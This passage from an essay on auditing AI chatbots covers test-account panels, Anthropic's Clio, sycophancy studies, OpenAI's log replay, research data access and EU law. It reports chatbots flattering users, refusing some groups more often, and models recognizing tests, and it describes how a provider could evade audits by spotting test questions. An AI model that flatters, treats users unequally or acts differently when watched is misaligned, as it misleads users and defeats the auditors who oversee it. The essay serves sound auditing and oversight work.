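true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1 percent. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If that rate were 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the same number of flags would mean a true rate of 0.21 percent.

Next, the provider compares rates between groups of users. The groups should be based on the information the product has about people or what it does differently for them, such as whether memory is on, what the stored memories are about, and which model version or trial the account has. The provider should count users as well as conversations, because 300 flagged chats could come from 300 people or from one. A gap between groups doesn't by itself show unequal treatment. For example, people whose memories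 mention a lawsuit probably ask more legal questions, and the chatbot may refuse those questions for everyone.

To rule that out, the provider sends the same test requests from a panel of accounts. In the earlier example, a chatbot refuses 5 percent of ordinary requests from most users, but 55 percent from the 2 percent of users whose memories mention a legal dispute. A panel of 300 randomly chosen accounts would include about six affected users. If each account sends ten ordinary requests, the provider could investigate any account that gets five or more refusals. An affected account has a 74 percent chance of reaching that threshold, while the chance that at least one unaffected account reaches it is only about 2 percent.

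With 3,000 answers, this panel has a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one affected account. Comparing the average refusal rate before and after the update would take about 16,300 answers. But the panel works only if its accounts have realistic memories, so they must belong to consenting users or contain convincing copies of such memories. Repeating the questions every two weeks, as Dai and colleagues do in their public monitor of refusals, would also show when something changed.

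Finally, the provider's staff investigate the accounts and groups that stand out. They should first repeat the test with new questions, since some accounts will stand out by chance. They can then look for the cause by turning memory off or replaying the recorded requests.

### What providers have found in their logs

Anthropic's Clio searches logs for patterns without having people read the conversations. A model first summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

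In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of analysis.

Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for. It exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that the company's safety filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and conversations about the game Dungeons & Dragons. A job applicant whose request was wrongly flagged would have had little chance of recognizing the pattern.

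The minimum group size protects privacy, but it can also remove the small groups in which tailored misbehavior would appear. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum size and the final privacy check. Only a few authorized staff can see the results, which Anthropic can link to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding very rare behavior and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

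Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up about 40 percent of the traffic, so an overall average would have been a poor measure of the risk to people seeking personal advice.

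The rates are approximate. The AI classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether Claude's treatment of a particular person had changed over months.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations much like Maya's and Jonas's. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. An AI judge found sycophancy in 9 percent of these. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Relationship questions made up 12 percent of the requests for guidance but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was sycophantic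 in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of those where the user didn't.

Anthropic used these findings to create training scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7. It then gave the new model real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios. The judge in the original analysis was a Claude model, so it could share some of the faults it was used to detect.

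OpenAI has used logs of recent ChatGPT conversations to look for faults in a new model before release. It removes the last answer from each conversation and has the new model write another. Using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, it predicted how often several models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst predictions were off by about a factor of ten, and the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

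These published rates cover different topics, models and levels of severity. To detect tailored sycophancy, the companies would also have to compare users with and without stored memories. They could adapt OpenAI's method by having the model answer each message twice, once with the user's memories and once without.

### Lessons from social media

Outsiders have to take such figures largely on trust, a problem familiar to social media researchers. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that sent researchers copies of the political ads they saw on Facebook. In August 2021, Facebook cut off the project by disabling the researchers' accounts, even though the volunteers had agreed to share what they saw. The company said the extension collected data without permission and cited its privacy commitments to the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission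 replied that its agreement with Facebook did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Other platforms restricted or closed the tools that researchers had used to collect public posts. Official research tools have since replaced some of them, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, found large gaps between the data from two of these tools and what users saw. They ran an Instagram account during the 2024 US election campaign and a TikTok account before the 2025 German election, and recorded over 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended. They could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts through the official tools.

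Much of the Instagram gap came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers from full access. These accounts produced 49 percent of the recommended posts. Meta later lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers and then to 100, which would exclude only 2.5 percent of the posts, so the original figure is out of date. But Meta chose the minimum each time, and researchers who relied on its data alone could not have measured what was missing.

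The missing posts were also disproportionately political. By March 2025, 54 percent of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. A collection of chatbot logs could also be skewed if people tend to delete conversations that embarrassed or upset them.

Researchers also received only 42 percent of the data fields attached to each Instagram post and 17 percent of those attached to each TikTok post. This evidence is weaker because the Instagram figure comes from one post and the TikTok figure from a 2023 comparison. The missing fields appeared to include warnings and limits on sharing. Similar gaps in chatbot data might hide which model answered or which memories it used.

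Donated data can fill some of these gaps. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the TikTok data that researchers can get from user donations and from the official tool. Only the donations included the place where a user created a post, and neither source recorded the platform's moderation decisions. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) also found the official data incomplete and inconsistent, and argues that TikTok should let researchers collect data directly from its pages as well.

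### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. This right covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access. It has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke the data-access rule.

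These duties apply to a service only after the Commission designates it, however many users it has. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Designating the search feature might still leave out conversations that involve no search. A platform that is already designated, such as X, must assess the risks of its features, including built-in chatbots such as Grok.

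The rule that Bekavac and Mayer tested covers publicly accessible data, so it would be of little use for studying chatbots, whose conversations are mostly private. A more promising part of the Act lets approved researchers request internal data through a national regulator to study risks to society. If a chatbot came under that rule, researchers could ask for refusal rates among users with and without the chatbot's memory feature turned on.

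The EU AI Act covers the models behind the major chatbots, whether or not the Digital Services Act applies to those chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

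The AI Act gives independent researchers no general right to see a provider's logs or test its users' accounts. The Commission could also miss personalization if it evaluated a model only through the API. Incident reports would be unlikely to reveal a model's slight tendency to take each user's side, because no single answer would count as a serious incident.

### When the provider recognizes a test

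Outside tests are reliable only if the provider treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. It could compare incoming questions with published benchmarks, send any matches to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. It could also use the advertised model more often when someone's questions looked like an audit. The researchers present these as possible attacks and do not report catching a provider using them.

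A chatbot provider could similarly turn off memory or allow more thinking time when it recognizes a test question. Repeating the questions would not expose this, because every repetition would get the same special treatment. Auditors could instead send both well-known questions and newly written ones from the same ordinary accounts. If sycophantic answers were much more common for the new questions across many matched pairs, the provider might be recognizing the old ones. The new questions might also be harder, so the auditors would have to use a model they ran themselves to check that the two sets were equally difficult.

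Outside researchers have difficulty sending test questions without the provider noticing. When Wang and colleagues compared chat interfaces with APIs, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the providers' bot defenses. They have published their software, so other teams can repeat the tests, but a provider could also learn to recognize its traffic.

The model itself may recognize a test even if the provider does nothing. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labeled almost 100 percent of conversations from traditional benchmarks as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic built from real conversations. Realistic questions therefore help with both problems.

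Processors that sign a statement of what software they run could make it harder for providers to secretly switch models. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, Cai and colleagues found that this protection reduced the server's text output by less than 3 percent. However, providers would have to adopt it, and users would have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Proposals for outside access

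Researchers can already use public conversations in place of private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. The rates of unwanted behavior in these answers were typically within a factor of three of those in real ChatGPT traffic, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents. WildChat also contains no ChatGPT memories, so this approach would miss faults that depend on them.

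Four other proposals could give researchers a better view:

| Proposal | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic user profiles | Invented memories and histories that resemble those of real users | Unusual users may be missing |
| Protected data rooms | Analysis of real logs on computers the provider controls or approves | The provider can limit the data and the methods |
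| Legal protection | Safety from bans and lawsuits for researchers who test products responsibly | It doesn't reveal hidden settings or logs |
| Independent user panels | Repeated answers from the accounts of people who agree to take part | Volunteers may differ from other users |

Wang, Ho and Koyejo propose that companies explain how personalization works and give researchers anonymized or synthetic profiles that match the overall pattern of real ones. Researchers could then add the profiles to test questions and measure how they change the model's answers, without seeing anyone's data. But a modest set could easily miss rare types of user, so the provider should deliberately over-represent those users.

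A data room would let researchers measure how common a fault is among real users, which synthetic profiles cannot show. Its usefulness would depend heavily on the conditions of access. In Meta's and TikTok's versions, researchers may need approval for their code, and the company can review results before they leave the system. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week and forbids combining its data with other sources without written permission. A similar ban for chatbots would prevent researchers from comparing the answers that panel members received with the provider's records of the same conversations, which is one of the most useful checks.

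An independent panel is the only one of the four that collects evidence the provider has not selected. It need not be very expensive. Half an hour from each of 300 people would cost $1,800 at the $12 an hour that Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid their participants, plus the cost of recruitment, software and analysis. But the Ad Observatory case shows how easily a company can shut down such a project, so a panel needs legal protection to last. The best arrangement would probably combine a protected panel, which can detect a difference between users, with a data room, where researchers can find out how many people that difference affects.

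Providers have reasonable objections, most seriously about privacy, because chat logs can contain medical, financial and family details. Even summaries carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from those that Clio produces. Privacy is a strong argument against handing over raw conversations, but a much weaker one against using synthetic profiles or a panel of people who have agreed to take part. A data room could limit researchers to publishing rates for groups above a minimum size, and an independent reviewer could check smaller groups without publishing details about them.

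Providers can also argue that outside research would help people get around their safety filters. But researchers can check whether refusals differ between users by comparing refusal rates, without knowing how the filters work. They could report dangerous findings to the provider first and delay publication until it has fixed the problem. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their AI classifier, so other companies can measure the same behavior without sharing any conversations.

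Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms could protect themselves by registering researchers' accounts or internet addresses. But a chatbot provider would then know which accounts to treat well. An independent body could keep the list instead and confirm that an account belonged to a researcher only if the provider tried to block it.

If a provider's engineers know the test questions, they may improve the model's answers to those questions without improving its behavior elsewhere, even if they aren't trying to cheat. The panel's organizers could keep a small, fixed set of questions to track changes over time and regularly replace the rest, publishing the replaced questions so that others can check the results.
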